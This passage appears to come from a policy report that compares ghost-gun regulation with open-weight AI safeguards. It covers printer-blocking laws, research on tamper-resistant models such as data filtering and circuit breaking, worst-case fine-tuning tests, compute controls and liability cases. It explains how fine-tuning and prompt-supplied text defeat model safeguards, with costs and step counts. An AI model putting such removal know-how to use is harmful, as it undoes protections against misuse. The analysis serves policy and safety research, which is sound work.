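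Both legislatures left the technical standard to others. New York gives the job to a panel of experts. Its requirement that printers carry the software starts in 2029, or later if the panel finds that it isn't yet feasible. California's main duty can't begin until ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes technical standards, has acted, as Udinmwen (2026) explains in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*. California exempts existing machines.

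These arrangements protect manufacturers from having to meet an impossible standard, but they also make delay easy. Standards bodies usually work by agreement among their members, and printer companies that dislike the rule would have little reason to hurry. The exemption then adds further delay. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that the world already has more than 3 million 3D printers, up from about 30,000 in 2012. A buyer who wants a printer without the software will be able to find one second-hand for years.

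### Objections to printer blocking

Decker's association supports both laws, but he told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print somewhere else. He also expects stricter software to block more harmless objects, because guns use the same tubes, brackets and pins as other machinery. Conversion devices are a particular problem because they are small and simple, so more ordinary parts will resemble them.

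A low error rate would still affect many people. Suppose 3 million printers each do one job a day and the software wrongly rejects one harmless job in 1,000. It would stop 3,000 lawful jobs every day, and somebody would have to handle the complaints. Blocking only closer matches to gun designs would reduce these errors but let more altered designs through.

Supporters reply that the technology is ready. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, says geometric search is mature and already in use. His company stands to gain from the laws. Finding similar parts in an engineering firm's catalogue is also easier than catching a designer who is trying to avoid a match.

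In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg compares the rule to the limits on printing money. Many copiers and image programs do block copies of banknotes. But central banks issue few designs and put patterns on them for machines to detect. Gun designers have no reason to put such a mark on their files, and they can publish a new version whenever they like.

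Owners could also avoid the check by changing a printer's firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Many hobbyists use open-source firmware, which anyone may inspect and rewrite, so an owner could install a version without the check. A legislature could require manufacturers to lock their printers against such changes, but that would hinder people who repair old machines or improve new ones, and it would not affect printers built from general-purpose parts.

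The privacy objection depends on where the check happens. If the printer sends each design to a company's server, the company sees everything its customers make, including unreleased products and medical devices. A check inside the printer avoids this, but every printer then needs a copy of the library and regular updates to it. Storing measurements of each gun part instead of its design would at least keep the library from becoming a collection of gun files.

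Bragg's best argument is that some of the people printing guns are young beginners. His office has had cases of young people who told investigators that YouTube led them from videos about shooting games to instructions for printing a gun. A teenager with a new printer and a downloaded file is much less likely than a trafficker to replace the firmware, so if blocking works at all, it will probably work on beginners. Bragg also hopes that manufacturers will prefer putting the software in every printer to building separate models for New York.

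Stopping beginners achieves less with AI models than with firearms, because beginners can download a copy of a model that a skilled person has already modified. A model's built-in limits therefore have to withstand the best attackers, at least until the model is too old to matter.

### Making a model resist modification

Ordinary refusal training falls far short of that, because anyone can remove it in minutes. Researchers have tried to do better by training models so that the dangerous abilities themselves are hard to recover.

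Some methods start with a finished model. Unlearning trains it to do badly on dangerous material while keeping its performance on everything else. Circuit breaking, a version of unlearning, trains the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activity and harmless ones leave it unchanged. Latent adversarial training disturbs the internal activity in ways that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. Other methods simulate an attacker by repeatedly fine-tuning the model for harm during training and adjusting the weights until the attack works less well.

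Researchers usually measure resistance in steps. In one step of fine-tuning, the model processes a small batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights once. Inventors often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. The defences do much worse when other researchers attack them, according to Casper and colleagues. Many fail within dozens of steps, and the best have held for several hundred. Those that hold longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

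One explanation is that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. Fine-tuning tends to make a shallow change to a model's behaviour and leave its underlying abilities intact, so an attacker only has to undo that change. This suggests keeping the knowledge out from the start by removing dangerous material from the training text.

### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens with more instructive and specialised material. They trained one model on unfiltered text for comparison.

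The researchers chose to remove biology related to weapons. They had another AI model draw up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. A simple program then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer and were kept without further checks. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage.

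In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed the suspect documents from the final stage and put back the ones that looked harmless, which cut the removals there to 4.96%. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtering caught plenty of ordinary science, much as a printer's software might reject an ordinary bracket. But nobody is waiting for a particular document to reach the model, so a false match does less harm here than at a printer, unless the model becomes noticeably worse.

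The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension, but far worse on questions close to weapons-related biology. In the original set of these questions, a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest of four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they didn't show the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

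The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied to finished models. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

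The filter failed when the user supplied the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read a scientific text and draw an answer from it. Circuit breaking did better on this test, and the two defences together protected against more attacks than either alone. None of these defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

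| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed more than ten times sooner | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Held, perhaps slightly better than filtering alone | Held | Failed |

How much this failure matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the dangerous text is easy to find, the user can read it without a model. But a beginner may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them, and models with search tools can now do both. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that nobody has properly tested whether large models also search better in fields they know. If they do, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less dangerous than an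 unfiltered one.

The team also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the scientific documents behind their list of terms in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with blatant errors, and added these to the final stage of training. This didn't help, and the false documents often raised the models' scores, possibly because exposure to the subject improved the models' guesses.

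### How far the result extends

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and fairly weak even for their size. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model answered half of the original biology questions correctly. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might piece together a filtered subject from traces that the filter missed. Casper and colleagues treat this as unsettled, but they mention that OpenAI's researchers found the filtering they tried on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they filter or how, so it is hard to tell whether the model's size or the filter's quality was the cause.

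How well filtering works also depends on the subject. It seems to work best for a whole field of technical knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. It works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can learn from a few examples. Hacking is a harder case still, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge, and a model trained without material on software flaws would be of little use for repairing them.

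Later assessments have reached broadly similar conclusions. In July 2026 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which calls the filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It still lists reliable unlearning as a research problem, and warns that societies can't rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

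Even the safeguard that is hardest to remove can be cheap to remove. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. At the same speed, 300 steps would take half an hour. The attacker also needs a large collection of suitable text and some skill in training models. For a beginner, these may be greater obstacles than the computing cost, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck the data is.

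### Testing the worst case before release

Somebody will try to remove whatever safeguards a model has, so a developer can learn more by attacking its own model before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers removed the refusals and also trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, as a well-funded attacker might.

For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it in a programming environment on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "high" risk in both areas. It did slightly better in biology than the open-weight models already available, but not enough to greatly change what the public could get. OpenAI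 said these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The study is a better guide to the danger of a release than tests of the intact model, and its use of web browsing accounts for the weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models. According to Casper and colleagues, as of March 2026 gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of harmful fine-tuning.

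One problem with the method is that it compares a new model with those already available. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release raises the level of danger allowed for the next, and small steps can add up to a large one. The comparison with o3 is better in this respect, because it refers to a level of risk that OpenAI had defined in advance. Another problem is that after release, people find better ways to train the weights and connect them to better tools, so a worst case measured in 2025 may not be the worst case in 2027. The developer also chooses the attacks and judges the results, although it has an interest in releasing the model.

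A regulator could deal with some of this by having an outside laboratory do the test. The state could also require developers to repeat the test for models still in wide use. A bad result would come too late to recall the model, but hospitals, software companies and others would know they need to prepare.

### Controlling the computing equipment

Printer laws target the tool because the files are so hard to control. The corresponding tools for AI are the chips that train and run models. Removing safeguards takes far less computing than the thresholds governments already use, and filtering would not change that. The table uses the earlier estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

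| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning | 2.1 × 10^17 |
| The 10,000-step attack on a filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| The same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| California's threshold for a frontier developer | 10^26 |

Filtering raises the attacker's computing needs about 600-fold in this comparison, from the first row to the third. That is a real improvement, but from a very low starting point. A rented server with eight leading chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish the larger job in about 11 hours. California's threshold is still nearly 800,000 times higher than that job's total, and teaching the model a new language in the earlier example also took more computing.

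A chip also could not easily detect the job and block it, as a printer might block a pistol frame. A printer receives a shape, which gives some indication of the object's purpose, whereas a chip receives long lists of numbers to multiply. Fine-tuning a model on chemical weapons involves the same multiplications as fine-tuning it on chemistry homework, and only the input text differs.

Hardware locking would make a model run only on approved chips. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is practical for most users, since it needs specialised secure hardware that smaller organisations may not be able to afford. It would also remove much of what people value in open weights, because users could no longer run the model on whatever hardware they own. Casper and colleagues see a possible use for it as a temporary stage before full release.

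Controls on computing power are more useful when a task needs a lot of it, such as training a leading base model or running the biggest open-weight models on rented servers. A cloud company could ask these customers to identify themselves and cut off those it catches misusing a model, as developers of closed models do. But it would have to know what its customers were doing, and many of them pay for privacy. As smaller models become more capable, fewer attackers will need to rent servers.

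### What "hard to modify" would mean in law

A law could require developers to make open-weight models hard to modify for harmful purposes, as AB 1127 in effect requires of pistols. The regulator would have to decide how to measure that difficulty. Training steps are convenient for researchers but would be a poor legal measure, because an attacker can use more text in each step or make larger changes to the weights. The money and working time an attacker needs are closer to what matters, but both fall as equipment and software improve, so a fixed threshold would become a weaker standard every year.

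Whether a safeguard passes a test can depend on which attack the testers choose. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging, compression and several other changes that can weaken safeguards, and report that defences which withstand one attack often fail against another. Even the settings of a single attack can make a defence look strong or weak. No standard set of tests exists yet. If a law named only fine-tuning, developers would have an incentive to build models that resist fine-tuning and little else, just as a gun company might change only the part that a statute mentions.

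The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would pass the kind of test suggested earlier for a functional threshold, in which a tester has 24 hours and $1,000 of computing, because they withstood an attack that fits easily within those limits. They would fail if the tester could also put scientific papers in the prompt. The second test is closer to what a real attacker would do, but a model that can't use a document it has been given is a poor assistant for a biologist. Legislators would have to decide how much of that usefulness to give up, and for which subjects.

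The standard would also need to measure what lawful users lose. A developer could make a model very hard to modify by making it stop working properly after any further training, but that would also prevent a company from adapting it to Welsh. So the tester should also fine-tune the model for several harmless purposes, and check both that it learns and that its safeguards survive. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, safeguards from filtering survived harmless fine-tuning well, while those from circuit breaking did badly.

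A test must also specify whose effort it measures. A consumer-safety test might measure what an ordinary buyer could do with household tools, which is roughly AB 1127's approach and suits a product that people convert one at a time. A test for a model should consider the most capable attacker likely to share the result, who might be a hobbyist with years of experience or a company selling modified models. It should therefore use experienced attackers and measure the effort needed for the first success, because everyone after that only has to download the result.

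With present methods, every capable open-weight model would probably fail a strict version of this standard, while a lenient version would let through models that a determined person could modify for a few hundred dollars. A more workable law might replace the general demand for resistance with requirements that developers filter a short list of subjects with few civilian uses from their training data, publish what they removed, and report how the model performed after a serious attempt to restore the knowledge.

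## Civil liability of sellers, developers and hosts

Design rules set out in advance what a company may sell. A civil suit usually comes later, when someone asks a court to make the company pay for harm or stop breaking the law. Such suits helped close the largest American maker of gun kits, even though federal law protects most of the gun industry from them. AI developers have no such protection, but anyone suing over a modified model would face obstacles that the gun-kit cases mostly avoided.

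### The gun industry's shield

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 shops and 4 distributors. It argued that they had created a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety) and had driven up the city's police and hospital costs. Plaintiffs from 30 states eventually brought similar suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Congress responded in 2005 by passing that act, which bars most civil suits over someone else's criminal misuse of a gun and which Glock now invokes. Supporters of the act feared that a single successful suit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents answered that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits (claims for civil wrongs) filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry.

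The act has several exceptions, including one for some claims about defective products. The most important one for kits is the "predicate exception", which lets a suit proceed if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. A general law may not be enough. When New York City relied on the state's criminal nuisance law, a federal appeals court held that the exception didn't cover that law.

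Nine states have since passed laws that place duties specifically on gun companies, such as taking reasonable precautions against trafficking. Everytown Law, which sues gun companies, lists these laws as a new route for plaintiffs in its litigation manual (2026). The National Shooting Sports Foundation says Maryland's law is an attempt to get around the federal liability shield. A federal judge dismissed the Foundation's challenge to that law, and the Foundation appealed in November 2025, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Appeals to Fourth Circuit to Block Maryland Anti-PLCAA Law* (2025).

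The shield covers gun makers and sellers only if they have a federal licence. A company that said its kits were not firearms had no reason to get a licence, and without one the shield did not cover it. If the kits were firearms, selling them without serial numbers or background checks broke the law and could trigger the exception. The company could still argue that it hadn't broken the law knowingly, especially if ATF had once told it that its frames needed no serial number.

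According to Everytown Law, a California court refused to apply the act's liability shield when a survivor of a school shooting sued an unlicensed seller. A man barred from having guns had ordered a kit from the seller and built a pistol, which his son used to kill two classmates. San Francisco's district attorney avoided the shield in another way, by accusing the kit maker Blackhawk of misleading its customers about the law. The court in that case held that the act did not apply because the claim didn't depend on anyone's misuse of a gun.

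Those were trial-court rulings, and the appeals courts have left much of the question open. In *New York v. Arm or Ally, LLC* (2026), the Second Circuit sent New York's suit against ten kit sellers back to the trial court. The trial judge must now decide whether each product counts as a firearm under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision on kits, and reconsider the shield.

### How Polymer80 came to close

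Polymer80 made the "Buy Build Shoot" kit that Justice Gorsuch used as his main example. Smoking Gun's *Baltimore Wins Landmark $62M Verdict Against Hanover Armory* cites an ATF finding about the home-made guns without serial numbers that police recovered from 2017 to 2021. Polymer80 was the manufacturer in 88% of the cases where investigators could identify one, which made it an obvious defendant for cities with a ghost-gun problem.

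Washington DC sued Polymer80 in 2020 under the District's consumer-protection law for telling customers that its products were legal there when they were not. The court found only 19 direct sales to residents, and the District did not have to prove that any of those guns had hurt anyone. But the false claims had stayed on the company's website for at least 1,198 days, and the court imposed a penalty for each day, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Wins Judgment Against Ghost Gun Manufacturer Polymer80* (2022). The penalties totaled $4,038,000, or more than $200,000 for each gun sold. The court also permanently banned sales to residents.

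Los Angeles sued Polymer80, alleging public nuisance and unfair business practices. The case settled in May 2023, before the court decided whether the liability shield applied. Polymer80 agreed to pay $4 million and to stop selling kits in California without serial numbers and background checks (Los Angeles City Attorney, *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Announces $5 Million Settlement*, 2023). Its two founders had to pay another $1 million personally, which they would have owed even if the company had closed.

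Two sheriff's deputies also sued Polymer80 after a man with a felony record shot them with one of its guns. According to Everytown Law, they argued that the company knew its kits would attract criminals and took no reasonable steps to keep them out of the wrong hands. They settled in December 2023.

Baltimore sued Polymer80 for public nuisance, negligence and breaches of consumer-protection law (Circuit Court for Baltimore City, *Stipulation of Settlement and Dismissal of Public Nuisance and Negligence Claims*, 2024). Polymer80 paid $1.2 million and agreed to stop advertising in Maryland and to stop selling ghost guns to Maryland residents (City of Baltimore, 2024). Two months later, Philadelphia settled with Polymer80 and a distributor, JSD Supply, for $1.3 million over four years (City of Philadelphia, 2024).

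In its complaint, the City of Philadelphia (2023) alleged that Polymer80 adapted to pressure by ending sales of complete kits and selling the same parts separately. Later, its website sent customers to a second shop for the frames, and that shop linked to a third for the jigs. In March 2023, seven months after the federal rule took effect, Polymer80 began selling frames and jigs together again.

The company had closed by August 2024. Its chief executive, Loran Kelley Jr., told The Trace (2024) that it "was getting sued left and right" and had to shut down to stop its losses. It was also under pressure from government. ATF had raided its factory in December 2020, several states had restricted kits, and the federal rule threatened its main attraction. One founder had predicted in a court filing that regulating its products as firearms would cut revenue by more than half, and perhaps by three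 quarters. Kelley told ProPublica (2022) that serial numbers wouldn't hurt the business but that background checks were a "critical threat". The new rules probably reduced the company's expected earnings, while the suits added costs it could no longer afford.

### The verdict against Hanover Armory

Hanover Armory, a gun shop less than seven miles from Baltimore, sold Polymer80 kits. Baltimore sued the shop for negligence, public nuisance and violating Maryland's consumer-protection law, according to CBS News' *Trial begins for Maryland gun shop accused of selling "ghost gun" kits*. The shop refused to settle, and the trial opened in August 2025.

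Hanover's main defence, in a motion quoted in Bearing Arms' *Baltimore Lawsuit Against Gun Store Heads to Trial* (2025), was that the city had "literally none" of the evidence needed to connect the shop to a home-made gun used in a Baltimore crime. Such evidence is hard to find when guns have no serial numbers, so accepting the argument would have let the shop benefit from the lack of serial numbers that the city was complaining about. A judge refused to end the case before trial.

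The city relied on the scale of Hanover's business instead of tracing individual guns. Its lawyers argued that Hanover had sold more ghost-gun products than Polymer80 and several other dealers in the state combined, all without background checks, as Segelbaum reported for the Baltimore news site The Banner. The jury deliberated for 90 minutes. It found that the shop's sales were a substantial factor in creating a public nuisance, according to Sanford Heisler (2025), a law firm that represented the city. The jury awarded $62 million, the largest verdict against a gun dealer in American history.

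Hanover had a federal licence, so Baltimore couldn't argue that the liability shield never covered it. UB Law Forum's *$62 Million Verdict Against Ghost Gun Manufacturer* (2025) says Maryland's 2022 law on untraceable guns made the verdict possible. Bearing Arms, a pro-gun site, replies that nobody had shown that Hanover's sales were illegal at the time. An appeals court might have resolved this dispute, but the parties settled in April 2026 for $2 million, about 3% of the verdict. The city's solicitor told The Banner that the settlement reduced the risks of an appeal.

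Hanover also agreed to stop selling conversion devices and kits without serial numbers, to give the city yearly sales reports, and to warn it whenever someone barred from having guns tries to buy one. The City of Baltimore (2026) says these terms were its priority. The verdict forced the shop to change its conduct but gives other plaintiffs no appeal ruling to rely on.

### Why Mexico lost

Ordinary gun manufacturers are much harder to hold liable. In 2021 the Government of Mexico sued seven of them, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. The shield plainly applied, so Mexico invoked the predicate exception, arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025).

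Justice Elena Kagan explained that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". She contrasted two earlier cases. In the first, from 1943, a mail-order pharmacy was an accomplice because it sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed, gave him discounts on his biggest orders and carried on after official warnings. In the second, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), social-media companies knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS were using their platforms and did too little to remove them. The companies were not accomplices, because they treated those users like everybody else.

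Kagan thought the gun manufacturers resembled the social-media companies. The gun manufacturers sold to independent wholesalers, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not identified the guilty dealers or any particular illegal sale. A manufacturer also did not become an accomplice by failing to supervise dealers or to make serial numbers that nobody could remove. The kit companies were closer to their customers. Polymer80 shipped directly to many of them, and plaintiffs accused it of breaking the law itself.

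Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreeing with the result, thought the main flaw in Mexico's case was that it did not tie its claims to particular statutory violations. Justice Thomas suggested that plaintiffs might need an earlier finding of guilt or liability before they could use the exception. If the Court adopted his view, few private victims could do so.

The 2005 act doesn't protect AI companies, so a victim could sue a developer for negligence without showing that the developer wanted a crime to happen. But Kagan's account of aiding and abetting applies well beyond guns, so a developer would not be an accomplice merely because it offers a model to everyone on the same terms, knowing that some people will misuse it.

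### What made the kit sellers suable

The kit companies were known firms that sold their products, and one manufacturer dominated the market. Plaintiffs could also quote the companies' marketing. Everytown Law says that sellers deliberately promoted the absence of background checks, although the statements that cost Polymer80 the most in Washington were about legality, not untraceability. Each possible defendant in a case about a modified model shares some of these features.

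| Feature of the kit sellers | Developer of the base model | Publisher of a modified copy | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known firm | Yes, though often abroad | Often only a username | Yes |
| Marketing that invites misuse | Rarely | Often, with words such as "uncensored" | Rarely in its own words |
| Commercial sale | Weights are usually free, but may promote paid services | Usually free, with a few paid services | Downloads are free, but companies pay for storage and computing |
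| Concentrated market | A few developers make the leading models | Most publish a single model | One site dominates |

The person who removes the safeguards is the most obviously at fault, but is the hardest to find and the least likely to be able to pay damages. The developer and the host are easier to sue, but less directly connected to the harm.

### The developer of the base model

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Foreseeability would be easy to show, because after years of published experiments no developer can plausibly say that it didn't expect people to remove a model's safeguards. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime, but they sometimes do so when the risk of that crime is what made the first party's conduct careless.

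Causation is harder to prove. Often nobody can tell which model a criminal used, and the developer can argue that the criminal would have managed with a competitor's model or a textbook. Baltimore overcame a similar problem by showing that Hanover supplied a large share of the local trade. A city could try this with a dominant base model, but download counts are much weaker evidence of misuse than recovered guns are.

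Courts have dealt with removed safeguards in product-liability cases for decades, and New York's decisions draw fine distinctions about when the manufacturer is liable. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial modification made after the sale, even if the modification was foreseeable. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the manufacturer had designed the forklift for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that the maker of a meat grinder might have to warn users about the danger of removing its guard.

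A developer would cite *Robinson*. A victim would reply that open weights are more like the forklift, because the developer publishes them partly so that people can change them. The comparison isn't exact, since a developer may intend people to adapt a model to legal drafting but not to remove its refusals. The duty to warn would do little here, because someone who removes a model's safeguards already knows what he is doing, whereas the worker at the grinder might have heeded a warning.

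The law is also unclear on whether a model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle. Character Technologies ran its own service, and a court might treat a model released as free files differently.

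European law will become clearer under a new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption would cover many hobbyists but probably not a company that publishes a model to promote its paid services.

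Licence terms give developers limited protection from liability. A clause against harmful use lets the developer sue a user who breaks it, and may be evidence that the developer took some care. A disclaimer of liability can bind the person who accepted it but not a stranger whom that person harms. Unenforced terms may hurt the developer's case in court. ProPublica reports that Polymer80 once declared "a strict policy" on its website against selling certain parts to people it knew to be felons, while federal investigators said they had found shipments to people whose records barred them from having guns.

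### The person who publishes the modified copy

A publisher who advertises a model as willing to help with crime would be the easiest of the three to hold liable. The closest precedent is a copyright case, *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement can be liable for its users' infringement. The file-sharing software was free and had lawful uses, but the companies behind it had courted users of Napster, a service known for pirated music. Courts haven't extended this rule to every type of harm, and advertising a model as "uncensored" invites crime less clearly than advertising it for fraud, because many people want an uncensored model for fiction or security research.

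The bigger problem is the practical one of finding an uploader who can pay damages. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the host hand over account records, but the records may contain only a throwaway email address, and the uploader may live abroad. Even if the victim identifies the uploader, that person may be a student with no assets. Suing uploaders one at a time would cost more than it could recover, and other people would already have copied the files.

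Companies that charge for access to modified models, such as the one 10a Labs described, are much better targets for lawsuits. They have payment records and advertisements, and a court order can shut down their servers. But winning a lawsuit against such a company would not remove any copies of its model that hobbyists had already made.

### The host

In the United States, a host's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating a provider of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. It does not protect a developer from liability for its own weights, or a modifier from liability for his own changes, because each created that material. A host that only stores an uploaded model has a strong claim to protection, though courts have had few opportunities to apply the law to weights.

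Section 230 can protect a website even against a claim about its design. In 2012 a man under a restraining order bought a pistol through Armslist, a website for gun advertisements, and killed his wife and two other women. The wife's daughter sued Armslist, arguing that the site's design made it easy to avoid background checks. In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred the suit, because the claim still treated Armslist as the publisher of the seller's advertisement. Hanover Armory could not have used this defence, because it sold kits itself.

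Section 230 doesn't protect against federal criminal charges, and it may not cover a host's own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged a fatal car crash, because the claim concerned the company's own design. By the same reasoning, a host that runs a modified model for paying customers, or offers rewards for making one, takes a greater legal risk than a host that only stores the files.

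European hosts have narrower protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly. This gives victims a reason to send notices, but a language model without safeguards is usually not illegal in itself, so a host may not have to act on a notice about one. America's Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, has a similar limit. Since May 2026 it has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, but it does not cover any models used to make them.

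Hosts already remove some models under their own rules. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for racism. Copies remained available elsewhere. Removing a model this way is quicker than a lawsuit, but the uploader has few ways to challenge the decision and the host is free to reverse it.

### Nudify sites and Civitai

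The best evidence of the effects of pressure comes from image generators. "Nudify" sites use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit, brought under California's unfair-competition law, alleged that the sites were breaking laws against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual pornography.

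By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. But the following month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on 85 nudify sites that together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Many relied on large technology companies for hosting or sign-in services. Those companies could cut off a site faster than a court could, but its operator could then move to another supplier or return under a new name.

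Civitai, the main website for sharing modified image models, came under commercial pressure. Researchers at Oxford University led by Will Hawkins had found nearly 35,000 models made to imitate identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and 96% depicted women. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. A model could be made on a home computer from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

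In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content after payment companies objected to it. Its card processor still withdrew in May because the site would not give up lawful adult material altogether, and customers had to pay in other ways, such as cryptocurrency. That month Civitai also banned all models of real people, citing new laws as well as the payment companies. Victims had complained for years without securing this change, which pressure from private business helped bring about within weeks.

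In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names that hid what they were. If the Oxford count is a fair guide to what Civitai had held, that is about one in seven. Some of the rest may have moved to private collections. Still, the ban would have made it harder for a teenager to get a classmate's likeness.

The payment companies could influence Civitai because it needed money. They have no such influence over a hobbyist who gives a model away, and little over a group that shares files directly between its members. Their decisions also had little to do with how much harm a model did. The card processor objected to sexual content in general, including lawful content, and neither the site's users nor the victims could appeal against its decision. A civil court is slower, but it has to give reasons and hear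 both sides.

### Whether liability would end open release

Developers who fear liability have a serious argument. A company that sells access to a closed model can charge enough to cover occasional damages, and can withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from each copy and can't recall any of them, so one release could expose it to claims for as long as people use the model. Universities and small companies would probably stop publishing first, because they could least afford to defend a suit. Users could then turn to Chinese models, whose developers are harder to sue in American courts.

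The gun industry made a similar argument in 2005, and some evidence suggests that the threat of lawsuits affects supply. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the shield increased handgun production and sales but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. This is only one study, but if it is right, legal protection encourages companies to sell more. That would support the fears about open release and explain why opponents of the shield want it repealed.

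An early version of the 2005 act would have let victims keep suing gun companies whose gross negligence or recklessness was a proximate cause of a death or injury. Congress dropped that provision, but legislators could use the same standard to limit liability for AI. A developer would be liable if, for example, its own tests showed that the modified model gave serious help with a biological weapon and it released the weights anyway. A host would be liable if it ignored a specific, well-supported warning about a model made for child abuse imagery, but ordinary uploads would carry little legal risk.

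A rule based on knowledge rewards companies for not finding out. A developer that never tests its model without safeguards can truthfully say that it didn't know what would happen. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving it takes years and access to internal emails. It would be simpler for a statute to require the test and let victims sue a developer that skipped it or hid the result. As with the exception for gun companies, the developer would then be liable for breaking a duty that legislators had set in advance. A developer that tested its model properly and didn't hide the result would have a defence even if someone later misused the model.

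A victim would still have to connect the harm to the model, and many would be unable to. Civil penalties can fill part of that gap. In Washington, Polymer80 paid a penalty for each day of false advertising, without proof that its guns had injured anyone. A regulator could likewise fine a developer for publishing false test results, whether or not a crime followed.

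## Offences for sharing or possessing gun files and modified models

Civil suits work best against companies with customers and money. Someone who gives away gun designs or modified models may have neither, but a prosecutor can still charge them with a crime. Criminal bans on files are harder to defend and enforce than bans on guns, because a file may count as protected speech and its owner may never take it out of the house.

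### The first printable pistol

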